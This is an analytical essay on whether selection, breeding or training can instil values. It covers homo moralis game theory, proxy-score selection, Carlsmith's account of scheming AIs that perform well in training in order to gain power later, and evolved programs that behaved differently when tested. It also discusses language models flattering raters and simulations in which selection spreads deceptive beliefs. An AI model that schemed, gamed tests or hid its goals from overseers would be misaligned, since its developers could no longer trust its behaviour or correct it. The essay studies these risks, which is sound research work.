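*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews three decades of models in which creatures inherit preferences, rather than a fixed behaviour for each situation as in older models of evolutionary game theory. Each creature understands its situation and chooses what it prefers. Its choice and its partner's choice determine its material payoff, such as food, which determines how many copies of its preferences enter the next generation. Creatures can prefer anything, including fairness or revenge, but a preference spreads only if acting on it brings a higher payoff than the alternatives.

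Economists study which preferences last by modeling a population that shares one set of preferences and adding a few mutants with another. The original preferences are evolutionarily stable if the mutants receive lower payoffs while they are rare.

The best-known result about moral preferences comes from *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013), which considers large populations whose members meet in pairs and allows almost any preferences. The result depends on assortativity, σ, which measures how much more often agents meet their own type than they would at random. A very rare mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and a member of the majority otherwise. The longer working paper, *Homo Moralis* (2012), calculates σ for several cases. It is 1/2 for full siblings who inherit their values from their parents, and 1/4 for half-siblings. Values learned at school can also produce assortativity.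 If graduates go into business with a former schoolmate 30% of the time and with a random graduate otherwise, σ is 0.3.

The preferences that selection favours belong to an agent that Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis*. Its utility function is

(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*)

where *x* is the agent's own action, *y* is its partner's, and π is the material payoff. The first part is what the agent actually gets. The second is what it would get if its partner acted as it does, which is a version of Immanuel Kant's advice to act only on rules you could want everyone to follow. The degree of morality, κ, runs from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for a purely Kantian one. Alger and Weibull prove that selection favours κ = σ.

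A rare mutant that does *y* among residents who do *x* meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so its average payoff is (1 − σ) π(*y*, *x*) + σ π(*y*, *y*). This is the utility function of a *homo moralis* with κ = σ. Residents with that function already choose the action that maximizes it, so a mutant can at best match their average payoff.

### A prisoner's dilemma with moral players

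Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player defects whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each.

Against a cooperator, a *homo moralis* values defecting at (1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1, or 5 − 4κ, because it gets 5 but would get 1 if both defected. It values cooperating at 3. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 3κ and defecting at 1.

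| Degree of morality κ | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 |

Cooperation becomes the best choice against a defector once κ reaches 1/3, and against a cooperator once it reaches 1/2, where the two choices tie. A player with κ of at least 1/2 therefore has no reason to defect, whatever the other does. Selection sets κ equal to σ, so full siblings are at this threshold and strangers who meet at random are far below it.

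The threshold of 1/2 applies when players must either cooperate or defect. If they can also randomise, full cooperation requires κ of at least 2/3, by Alger and Weibull's formulas. Suppose a player with κ = 1/2 defects 10% of the time against someone who always cooperates. Its own payoff rises from 3 to 3.2, a gain of 0.2. If both players did the same, each would average 2.89, a loss of only 0.11, because they would rarely defect at the same moment. A player with κ = 1/2 gives the gain and the loss equal weight, so it prefers to defect occasionally. Two such players end up cooperating two-thirds of the time.

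This also affects selection. Suppose that σ is 1/2 and that everyone always cooperates, earning 3 each. A rare mutant that decides by tossing a coin averages 4 against the residents and 2.25 against its own type, or 3.125 overall, so it spreads. Engineers who calculated the threshold for creatures that don't choose at random would get less cooperation than they expected if the creatures learned to toss coins.

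### Limits of *homo moralis*

*Homo moralis* is moral in a narrow sense. Alger and Weibull describe a game, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, in which a selfish visitor to a country benefits the locals more than a Kantian visitor does. The locals always choose action A, and when two of them meet, each gets a small payoff, say 0.5. Someone who chooses B against A gets 1 and gives the other person 2. A selfish visitor therefore always chooses B, and a local who meets this visitor gets 2. A Kantian visitor does what would be best if both people did the same. This means choosing A 60% of the time, because two people who both choose B get nothing. A local who meets the Kantian visitor averages only 1.1. The Kantian follows a principle that would be good for everyone to follow, but ignores the fact that the locals always choose A.

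The model fits some human behaviour. In experiments where one person receives money and may share it with a stranger, the giver hands over about 28% on average, according to a review of 129 papers that Alger and Weibull cite. A selfish agent would give nothing. In another experiment, about half the participants preferred 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person to 400 each. This preference is hard to explain as a dislike of inequality, but it is consistent with a fairly small κ. The experiments are weaker evidence about how the preferences arose, since there are many ways people could have learned to share.

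The same theory predicts that one individual will have different degrees of morality in different dealings. Someone who deals mostly with relatives at home and with random strangers at the market would be generous at home and close to selfish at the market. The theory also predicts that bred creatures would be selfish in their dealings with humans, because a creature with a new, kinder preference never meets its own type in those dealings, so σ is 0.

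The theory also doesn't apply directly when one side holds all the power, unless either side could have been the powerful one. In Alger and Weibull's example, chance decides which of two people has 11 units of wealth and which has 1. A rich *homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 gives away 3 units, because the rule it imagines everyone following would also have protected it if it had been poor. A creature that could never have been a human doesn't have this reason to be generous to humans.

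The model's result also depends on the population being very large, agents meeting in pairs, mutants being rare, and each agent choosing a best response to what it expects others to do. The model also fixes who meets whom in advance. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that such models are incomplete unless they account for how preferences affect whom people meet and how meeting patterns in turn shape preferences. Kind creatures that can find each other could raise σ for themselves, and so could members of a clan that hates its neighbours.

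### When others can observe preferences

The most important assumption is that preferences are hidden, meaning that agents know how common each preference is but not what a particular partner wants. If agents are selfish, they stay selfish when preferences are hidden and partners meet at random. When partners can observe each other's preferences, selection can favour preferences other than selfishness even if meetings are random, because a visible preference changes how others behave.

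Alger gives an example with two people fishing in one lake. Each chooses an effort *x*, and the payoff is (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*², where *y* is the other's effort, so each person's fishing leaves less for the other. Two selfish people both choose an effort of 4 and get 16 each. Suppose instead that one of them is spiteful and tries to maximize their own payoff minus half of the other's. The spiteful one fishes harder, at about 4.52. The selfish one expects this and cuts back to 3.87, because there is less to catch. The spiteful one gets 16.02 and the selfish one about 15.

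This tiny advantage is enough for spite to invade. As spiteful players become more common, they meet each other more often, and in those meetings each gets only about 14.8. The stable preference in this game is a milder spite, in which players value their own payoff minus one-fifth of the other's. When everyone has this preference, each gets about 15.6, less than when everyone was selfish.

Teamwork has the opposite effect. If each person's effort makes the other's more productive by the same amount, the stable preference adds one-third of the other's payoff to one's own. A visibly altruistic partner works harder, which makes it worthwhile for the other to work harder too, and both do better than two selfish people would. Engineers could in principle use this effect by designing a world full of joint projects. But they would have to get the economics right throughout that world, because the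 same mechanism rewards spite wherever creatures compete for a limited supply.

It is unclear how far these results extend, since they come mostly from models that restrict creatures to one family of preferences, ranging from spite to altruism. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reports that two changes to the models undermine the conclusion that concern for others, whether kind or spiteful, can be stable. It suggests that the difficulty of learning and carrying out a complicated strategy may affect which strategy wins. Programs that could read each other's code would resemble creatures with visible preferences, but they could also use many strategies that the fishing model leaves out.

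### Selecting on a score

Engineers who choose which creatures reproduce or gain power have to rely on a proxy, such as a score on a test of kindness. How much their selection helps depends on how closely the score tracks what they care about.

Suppose each candidate has a score and a true worth, meaning how good it would be to give that candidate power. Both are measured in standard deviations (the typical distance from the average), with the average candidate at 0. If score and worth are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the relation between them is a straight line with random scatter), their correlation ρ fully determines how they are related. A candidate with a score of *s* has an expected worth of ρ*s*, and the standard deviation of its worth around that value is √(1 − ρ²).

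The top 1% of candidates have an average score of about 2.67. For a candidate with that score, a good test and a poor one give very different prospects:

| | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected worth | 2.14 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation around it | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Chance that worth is negative | 0.02% | 29% |
| Chance that worth is below 1 | 3% | 68% |

A negative result occurs once in 5,000 cases with the good test and more than a quarter of the time with the poor one. Selecting more strictly on the poor test helps only a little. Its top one in a million have an average score of about 4.95 and an expected worth of 0.99, less than half that of the top one in a hundred on the good test.

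An average candidate's worth is set at zero on this scale, but it need not be acceptable. If the average candidate would exterminate humanity, a candidate two standard deviations better might still do so, but more slowly. The calculation measures how much selection improves on the starting population, and engineers need other evidence to know how good that population was.

Assuming a bell curve can also make selection look safer than it is. Suppose that ρ is 0.8 for most candidates, but one in a thousand has a trait that guarantees a score of 10 whatever the candidate's worth, so the average worth of candidates with the trait is 0. A tenth of the top 1% have the trait, and the average worth of the top 1% is still about 1.9. If the engineers keep only the top 0.1%, nearly all of those they keep have the trait, and the average worth falls to about 0. The correlation across the whole population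 would still be about 0.76, so an ordinary check of the test would reveal almost nothing wrong.

This is a crude example of a heavy tail, where extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If errors in the score have a heavier tail than true worth, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and selecting hard enough brings expected worth back towards the average. If true worth has the heavier tail, the highest scores come mostly from exceptional candidates, and harder selection keeps raising expected worth. Engineers would struggle to tell which case they were in, because they have few extreme examples to study. It would be safer to pick at random from the top 1% than to take the single highest scorer, at least until someone had examined how the highest scorers got their results. Language models can learn to flatter the people who rate them, which suggests that errors of this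 kind happen in practice.

### The same behaviour from different motives

Even when behaviour scores perfectly, the motives behind it can differ. Suppose the *homo moralis* in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with randomising players is replaced with an altruist that adds half of its partner's payoff to its own. The altruist never considers what would happen if everyone did the same, yet two such altruists also cooperate two-thirds of the time, just as two moralists with κ = 1/2 do. An observer who recorded only their choices could not tell the two populations apart as long as they did not mix.

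The moralist and the altruist would behave differently in a new setting. If both knew that a partner always cooperates, as a trusting human might, the moralist would cooperate half the time and the altruist never would. The altruist would defect because it would gain 2 and counts the partner's loss of 3 as only 1.5.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, show that this coincidence is general. Under Alger and Weibull's theorem, *homo moralis* is stable against agents that behave differently, so the theorem doesn't exclude altruists that behave the same way. Their definition of stability also has a loophole. In some games, the players have no action that is a best response to itself, so the model assigns no payoffs, and *homo moralis* counts as stable only because there is nothing to compare. Akdeniz and colleagues tried to close the loophole by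 letting players randomise. If the moral agents judge each action separately and then randomise among the best, altruists can behave differently and earn more when they do. If the moral agents instead consider what would happen if everyone randomised as they do, altruists cannot beat them, but every equilibrium between two moral agents is also an equilibrium between altruists.

The theorem is better evidence about how evolved agents will treat each other than about why they will act that way. The reason matters to someone deciding whether to endorse the agents' values, because it determines what the agents will do in situations their ancestors never faced.

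Deliberate pretence is a harder case. Suppose the engineers allow only creatures that share food with newcomers to reproduce. One creature shares because it cares about newcomers. Another shares because it has worked out the engineers' rule and wants its descendants to survive until they can cover a continent with scent gardens. Both share every time, so they have the same number of offspring. If *z* is 1 for the sincere creature and 0 for the pretender, the covariance between *z* and fitness is zero, and the proportion of sincere creatures drifts as it would for any neutral trait.

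Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, analyses the same problem for trained AIs. Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. If good performance is a useful way to gain power, then many goals would lead an AI to perform well, but relatively few would lead it to do so for the reasons its developers want. Suppose only one creature in a hundred values sharing for its own sake, and the other 99 each have a different long-term plan. Selection for sharing will remove the creatures whose plans don't involve sharing, but it won't change the ratio of sincere sharers to successful pretenders.

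Counting goals can mislead, though, because pretending may be a disadvantage. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to work out how good performance serves its plan and keep looking for a chance to defect, and this extra reasoning could harm its performance. Over many generations, a small disadvantage would be enough for sincere creatures to displace pretenders. If pretenders left 1% fewer offspring, sincere creatures would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 900 generations.

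However, sincerity also has a disadvantage, because a sincere creature shares food when nobody is watching and a pretender keeps it. If pretenders gained 2% more offspring from the extra food and lost only 1% to their extra reasoning, selection would favour pretence. The engineers could shift the balance towards sincerity by staging false opportunities to cheat and removing the creatures that took them. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities harder for an AI to distinguish from traps, putting it under more time pressure, and making it reason in a form that people can read. Training can also penalise unwanted goals before an AI understands that it is in training, because until then those goals will sometimes lead it to perform badly.

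A pretender may also have trouble keeping its own goal. A plan to cover a continent with scents and a plan to cover it with music lead to the same behaviour while the engineers are watching, so nothing stops mutation from turning one into the other. Carlsmith similarly suggests that training might keep altering an AI's goals after the AI has begun to scheme. This gives a would-be schemer less reason to scheme, since the benefit may go to a successor that wants something else. But it doesn't help the engineers much, because the goal is no more likely to drift towards human values than towards anything else.

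In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed AI would scheme if it were somewhat more capable than humans, understood its situation and had been trained with standard methods. That is a personal judgement and doesn't carry over to bred creatures, whose chance of pretending would depend on how well they understood their breeders. Evidence from inside their minds could help separate sincere creatures from pretenders. But if the engineers used that evidence to choose which creatures to breed, it would become another proxy, and selection would also favour creatures whose minds only looked sincere.

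### What each guarantee requires

| Guarantee | Conditions | Standard of endorsement it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A value becomes more common | It covaries with fitness, and offspring inherit it faithfully enough | None by itself, since harmful values can meet the same conditions |
| Agents treat each other as *homo moralis* would | Preferences are hidden, meeting patterns are fixed, and neither side has a permanent advantage | Reflective endorsement of how they treat their own kind |
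| Selected candidates are better than average | The score tracks true worth, and its errors have no heavy tail | Acceptance over a stated alternative, if the starting population was good enough |
| Sincere agents replace pretenders | Pretending costs more offspring than secret cheating gains | Reflective endorsement, if the sincere value is one that humans approve of |

None of these guarantees ensures that the creatures share human values. To share them, the creatures would have to choose as humans would even in situations where a wrong choice had never hurt their ancestors' chances of being selected. Engineers could reduce the number of such situations by simulating more of them, but they cannot simulate a creature's first day with real power over humans if the creature can tell that the day is real.

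They could do more to influence how the creatures treat outsiders. Based on the models, one way might be to build a world in which strong and weak groups often meet, chance decides which group a creature is born into, and those who mistreat the weak leave fewer offspring. Kindness towards weaker strangers would then covary with fitness. Whether this kindness extended to humans would depend on whether the creatures had come to care about the weak in general, or only about groups they might have been born into.

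## Computer experiments with evolving agents

Researchers have bred agents in simple worlds, mostly small grids with food in them or games with two possible moves. These experiments can still show whether selection gives agents motives that differ from the selection criterion, and whether a person would recognise any of those motives as a value.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's move from the previous round. Axelrod attributed its success to being simple, never defecting first, retaliating promptly, forgiving, and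 not being designed to outscore its partner.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the tournament's surviving code and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the replays. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which had ways of escaping a cycle of retaliation, won about 31%. Programs cooperated unusually often, 75% of the time, partly because many entrants knew how the first tournament had ended and wrote programs that would cooperate well with Tit for Tat.

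Tit for Tat does badly when players make mistakes. If two copies of it are cooperating and one defects by accident, they start taking turns to defect, and each averages 2.5 points a round (alternating between 5 and 0) instead of 3. Another accident may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting and scoring 1 each. In a very long match, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves and average 2.25. Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, so a pair could expect its first accident after about 50 rounds, in matches that averaged 151 rounds. Under these conditions, Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat, and the overall rate of cooperation fell to 65%.

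The mix of opponents mattered just as much. In a noise-free tournament of 272 strategies, programs that researchers had trained, several of them by simulated evolution, took most of the top places. The best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th. The winners cooperated with each other and exploited weaker players. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that when 5% of moves went wrong, a program designed for noise came first, followed by two that had trained with it. Axelrod's list of virtues was good advice against the opponents in his tournaments, but some of it fails elsewhere. Knight and colleagues endorse a later list that recommends being a little envious.

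A tournament ranks programs, but selection begins only when the high scorers multiply. The ranking can then change because the opponents do. *CoopEval* (2026) applied this kind of selection to language models. Qwen-30B ranked second-best when all the models were equally common, but second-worst once the more successful models had spread. This can happen to any player that depends on weak opponents, since those opponents disappear first.

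The tournaments are good evidence that selection can favour conduct that people admire. They aren't evidence about values, because Tit for Tat essentially just copies the other player's last move, and calling it nice only describes its moves. People could accept it as a trading partner, but it has no values for them to endorse.

### Evolving what an agent finds rewarding

An agent with something like a value needs a way to tell good situations from bad ones, and enough flexibility to learn how to reach the good ones. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built agents like this and placed them in a grid with walls, carnivores, plants to eat and trees to hide in.

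Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network chose where to move based on what the agent saw, and the evaluation network used the same input to rate how good the situation was with a single number. If the number rose after a move, the agent became more likely to repeat that move in similar circumstances, and if it fell, less likely. Agents inherited both networks from their parents, with mutations. Experience then changed the action network, but the evaluation network stayed the same for life.

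An agent born with an evaluation network that gave high numbers near plants would learn to look for plants, while one whose network gave high numbers near carnivores would learn to approach them and probably die. Nobody told these agents that plants were good, so the evaluations that survived are simple evolved values, the counterparts of hunger and fear. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that animals need an evaluation system to learn anything useful, and that it has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

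Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more successful than those with only one. But they published few of their settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each design, stopping any population that lasted 2,000 steps. They also replaced the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules in some designs.

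| Design | Average survival in steps, neural networks | Average survival in steps, rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

The combination came first in both columns, which supports the original finding, but adding inheritance to learning made the neural populations last only 6% longer. Those that evolved without learning did slightly worse than randomly wandering agents, which lasted 864 steps. Perhaps the trials were too short for selection to have much effect.

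An evaluation network can also be wrong without doing much harm. If agents inherit actions that already take them away from carnivores, a mutant whose evaluation network rates carnivores highly will rarely get close enough to one for that rating to affect what it learns. The mistake therefore barely reduces its number of offspring and may spread by drift. If the carnivores later changed colour and the inherited actions stopped working, the mutant's descendants would learn to approach them. Engineers who had watched only the agents' behaviour would not have seen this coming.

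Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), asked more directly which built-in reward makes a learning agent most successful by a given measure of fitness. In one experiment, an agent lives among three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. It can't see the worm until it is on the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

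The agent's reward at each step is a fixed amount if it has just eaten, plus a weight multiplied by 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. This second part is zero if that was one step ago and approaches the full weight as *c* increases.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| For eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
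| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent that is rewarded only for eating is rewarded for exactly what the fitness measure counts, but it eats about one worm in its life. It plans as if it could see everything relevant, so it comes to expect food where it has eaten before and gets stuck. The best reward compensates for this error by keeping the agent moving. Under that reward, repeating an action after a gap of only two steps earns 0.49, more than three times the reward for eating a worm. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's model of appetite, which Singh and colleagues cite.

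In another experiment, food was inside closed boxes, and for the first half of the agent's life all the boxes were empty. The best reward function penalized hunger slightly less when the agent was beside a box that was just opening. Agents with this reward played with the boxes long before they held food, so they already knew how to open them when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents didn't always stop to eat.

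People value curiosity and play for their own sake, so these agents come closer to a recognisable value than Tit for Tat does. However, Singh and colleagues tested candidate reward functions (54,000 of them for the boxes) and kept the best, rather than breeding the agents. Their results therefore show which reward functions selection would favour if it could reach them. They also made novelty one of only two things the reward in the corridors could depend on, so the search only had to find how much weight to give it. And this curiosity is indiscriminate, so someone could happily endorse it in an agent that looks for worms and still be alarmed to find it in one that could open up anything, including people.

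### Evolving concern for others

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used a similar design to test whether selection could make agents care how others were doing. Five agents at a time, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick as fast as they can soon strip the orchard bare.

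Each agent learned from the apples it collected plus a bonus calculated by a small reward network. This network's inputs were the recent rewards of all five players, with older rewards counting less (one from 27 steps ago counted about half as much as a new one). Learning changed an agent's behaviour within games, and selection changed the reward networks more slowly. Wang and colleagues varied how agents were grouped for games and what the reward networks were selected for.

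| Reward network | Who plays together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random groups | A total reward of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No better |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's own reward | Random groups | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's own reward | Cooperators with cooperators | Very good in both |
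| One shared by all five players, selected on the group's total reward | Random groups | Very good in both |

With random groups and individual selection, the reward networks evolved to be selfish, as the theory of *homo moralis* would predict. The second row shows that putting cooperators together had no effect unless the agents also had a motive that selection could shape.

The successful motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find it rewarding when others were rewarded. In Harvest, the shared network gave large weights of opposite sign to its two internal signals, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Harvest required a more complicated rule to stop agents from overpicking. The same selection procedure thus produced different social preferences in two games with the same apples, which is a reason to doubt that roughly copying the human past will produce roughly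 human values.

Humans would recognise pleasure at other people's good fortune as a value, and many would endorse it on reflection. But much of it came from the experimenters' design choices. They selected the shared networks on the welfare of the group, so concern for the group's welfare is to be expected. In the version with individual selection, they calculated how cooperative each agent had been and sorted the agents by that measure, and a natural population may have no signal of cooperation that reliable. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly.

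An agent can also care about the group's total reward without caring about each member. Rewards were less equal in Cleanup than in Harvest even when the total was high, perhaps because some agents spent more time cleaning while others ate. Neither game included anyone outside the group. An agent that values its four companions' success in finding apples might be indifferent to a sixth agent, or might drive it off.

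### Meeting the criterion and defeating its purpose

In the experiments described so far, the agents did more or less what their designers hoped. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers whose agents did something else.

Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated bodies that could walk or crawl, and scored them on their average speed over a short test. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over, because a tower moves quickly as it falls. The score was a proxy for locomotion, and it was easier to raise by evolving height than by evolving the ability to walk.

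In Larry Yaeger's simulated ecosystem, creatures had to find energy to stay alive. Yaeger had mistakenly let them give birth without losing any energy. One species became mostly sedentary and lived by mating and then eating its young. This is more disturbing than a falling tower because the basic rules of the simulated world rewarded the behavior, without any score.

The case closest to the problem of pretence comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria made the inputs random, some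 programs began using their faster methods only part of the time, so a fraction of them still passed the test. He finally stopped the increase by tracking the speed of each lineage in the main environment.

A mutant that happened to stop on those particular inputs survived, and its descendants inherited the behavior, though none of these programs understood that they were being tested. Selection can therefore produce agents that act differently in tests than in the real world, even if no agent understands the difference. Engineers who plan to stage false opportunities to cheat can't assume that only clever agents will behave differently when tested.

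Researchers remember such stories because they are surprising, so a collection of them can't show how often selection produces something its designers didn't intend. But each one shows that it can happen, and the designers usually noticed only because the result looked absurd. A creature that is kind only when someone is measuring kindness would be much harder to spot than a falling tower.

### Selecting models by their test scores

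In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates what happens when people repeatedly use an imperfect test to decide which AI models to build on. The simulation follows a population through many rounds of selection, while the earlier calculation about selecting on a score covered only one.

Each model in the simulation is a collection of beliefs. Each belief has a score, which is how good it makes the model look on the test, and a true value, which is how much good it does in the world. The correlation between the two across all beliefs is ρ. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's result is the average score of the activated ones. A model's chance of being copied is proportional to *e* raised to the power β*F*, where *F* is its result and β is the strength of selection. With β at 5, a model with a result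 of 0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied as one with 0.3.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its score is positive but its true value is negative. Despite the term, nothing in the model intends to deceive anyone. Well-meant but bad medical advice would count if it pleased the graders.

In the simplest version, scores and values follow bell curves centred on zero. The share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is then 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25% for a test unrelated to true value, about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. Eicher ran the simulation 50 times at each setting:

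| Correlation ρ | Deceptive beliefs at the start | Deceptive beliefs at the end | Average true value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 35% | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

With the useless test (ρ = 0), selection made the population more deceptive. Selection removes beliefs with negative scores, and half of the beliefs that remain are harmful. If selection removed every belief with a negative score and no others, the deceptive share would reach 50%. By the same reasoning, the share would rise from 10% to about 20% at ρ = 0.8, so even a good test can leave many harmful beliefs.

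The average test result finished between 0.39 and 0.43 at every value of ρ, so someone who saw only the results could not have told a perfect test from a worthless one. Changing the strength of selection also made little difference to the outcome. The models did not mutate, so stronger selection only settled sooner on one of the original models.

Eicher then set up three clusters of beliefs. Benign beliefs had high scores and high value, neutral beliefs were slightly positive on both, and deceptive beliefs scored as well as benign ones but did as much harm as the benign ones did good. When deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the pool, they ended up as about 32% of the population's beliefs, and when they made up half the pool, they ended up as 55%.

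The 10% and 32% aren't directly comparable, because the 10% is the size of a cluster, while the 32% counts every belief with a positive score and a negative value, including many from the neutral cluster. If scores and values within each cluster are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other two clusters are equally large, about 24% of beliefs would be deceptive by the second measure before any selection. A rise from 24% to 32% is still bad news, but it is much smaller than the apparent tripling.

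Mutation made the problem worse. At the strongest selection setting, it raised the average test result from 0.70 to 0.96. But among the mutating populations, stronger selection went with slightly lower true value, even as the models kept improving on the test. True value fell from −0.058 at the weakest setting to −0.083 at the strongest.

### What reduced deception in the simulation

Eicher tested several remedies against a baseline. One was to keep updating the test so that it targeted deceptive beliefs that had become common. Used alone, this reduced average true value by 0.06. Another was to let the evaluators improve, so that ρ rose over time. This cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test results fell by 0.10 and the gain in true value was too small to be sure of. The best outcome came from combining updated tests, improving evaluators and mutation. True value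 rose by 0.12, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, and test results were about the same as at baseline. (Eicher's conclusion lists test results among the improvements, but the difference was −0.006 and not statistically significant.)

Mutation should help in this combination, because a better test can only select good beliefs if some model has them. But Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so two of them might do as well as all three.

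The results also depend partly on the simulation's assumptions. Improving evaluators help because the simulation raises ρ by assumption, whereas in reality the hard part is finding out how to raise it. An updated test can target deceptive beliefs only if someone has already discovered that they are harmful. True value affects which models get copied only through the score, so no model loses users by causing a disaster. That makes the simulation too pessimistic about harms that people would quickly notice, though it may be about right for slow or hidden ones. The effects of beliefs are independent and add up, so a belief that is harmless alone can't become dangerous in combination with another. Models also can't reason about the test, so the simulation leaves out the schemers that Carlsmith worries about.

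In Eicher's simulation, a belief's true value is a number for how good the belief is for the world, regardless of what anyone wants. The simulation is therefore relevant to whether people would be right to accept the selected models over others, but not to whether those models share human values.

### Selection among language-model agents

Language models can talk, plan and discuss fairness, so populations of them look far more like a society than agents in a grid do. But the models learned all this from human writing, so experiments with them can't show what evolution would produce from scratch.

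*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment of this kind by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024). Agents repeatedly decided whether to give something up so that another agent would gain. The most successful half survived each generation, and new agents wrote strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The rules were the same each time, so the difference must come from the models themselves. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) similarly argues that the norms such agents reach depend on the model's existing biases and the wording of the prompts.

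Newer models don't necessarily do better. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where individual and group interests conflict. In its model of cultural evolution, users copy other people's successful agents. Larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor in all three games. In groups of four, selection between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games, which is broadly what Wang and colleagues found with much simpler agents. Users in the model of cultural evolution choose agents only by payoff, so it doesn't allow for users who would refuse to run a selfish one.

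Pilgrim and colleagues removed all social interaction to isolate selection. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the same language model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt. The agents never learned what they were being paid for and remembered nothing between rounds.

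In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers were free, but each token (a word or part of a word) an agent produced cost 1. A third condition had no money, and two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost 500 | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
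| Each token costs 1 | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The second market selected against long answers and therefore against correct ones, although nobody wanted wrong answers. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. The agents that used the most tokens were usually the ones that worked through the problem, and across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator." In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

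This is the opposite of the hopeful case in which kindness spreads because it is linked to parental care. A trait that people care about can disappear because it is linked to a disadvantage, even though nobody selects against the trait itself and no agent pursues its own interest. The link in this experiment was well known in advance, but engineers who bred agents for low cost or high speed might not know which other traits they were breeding out.

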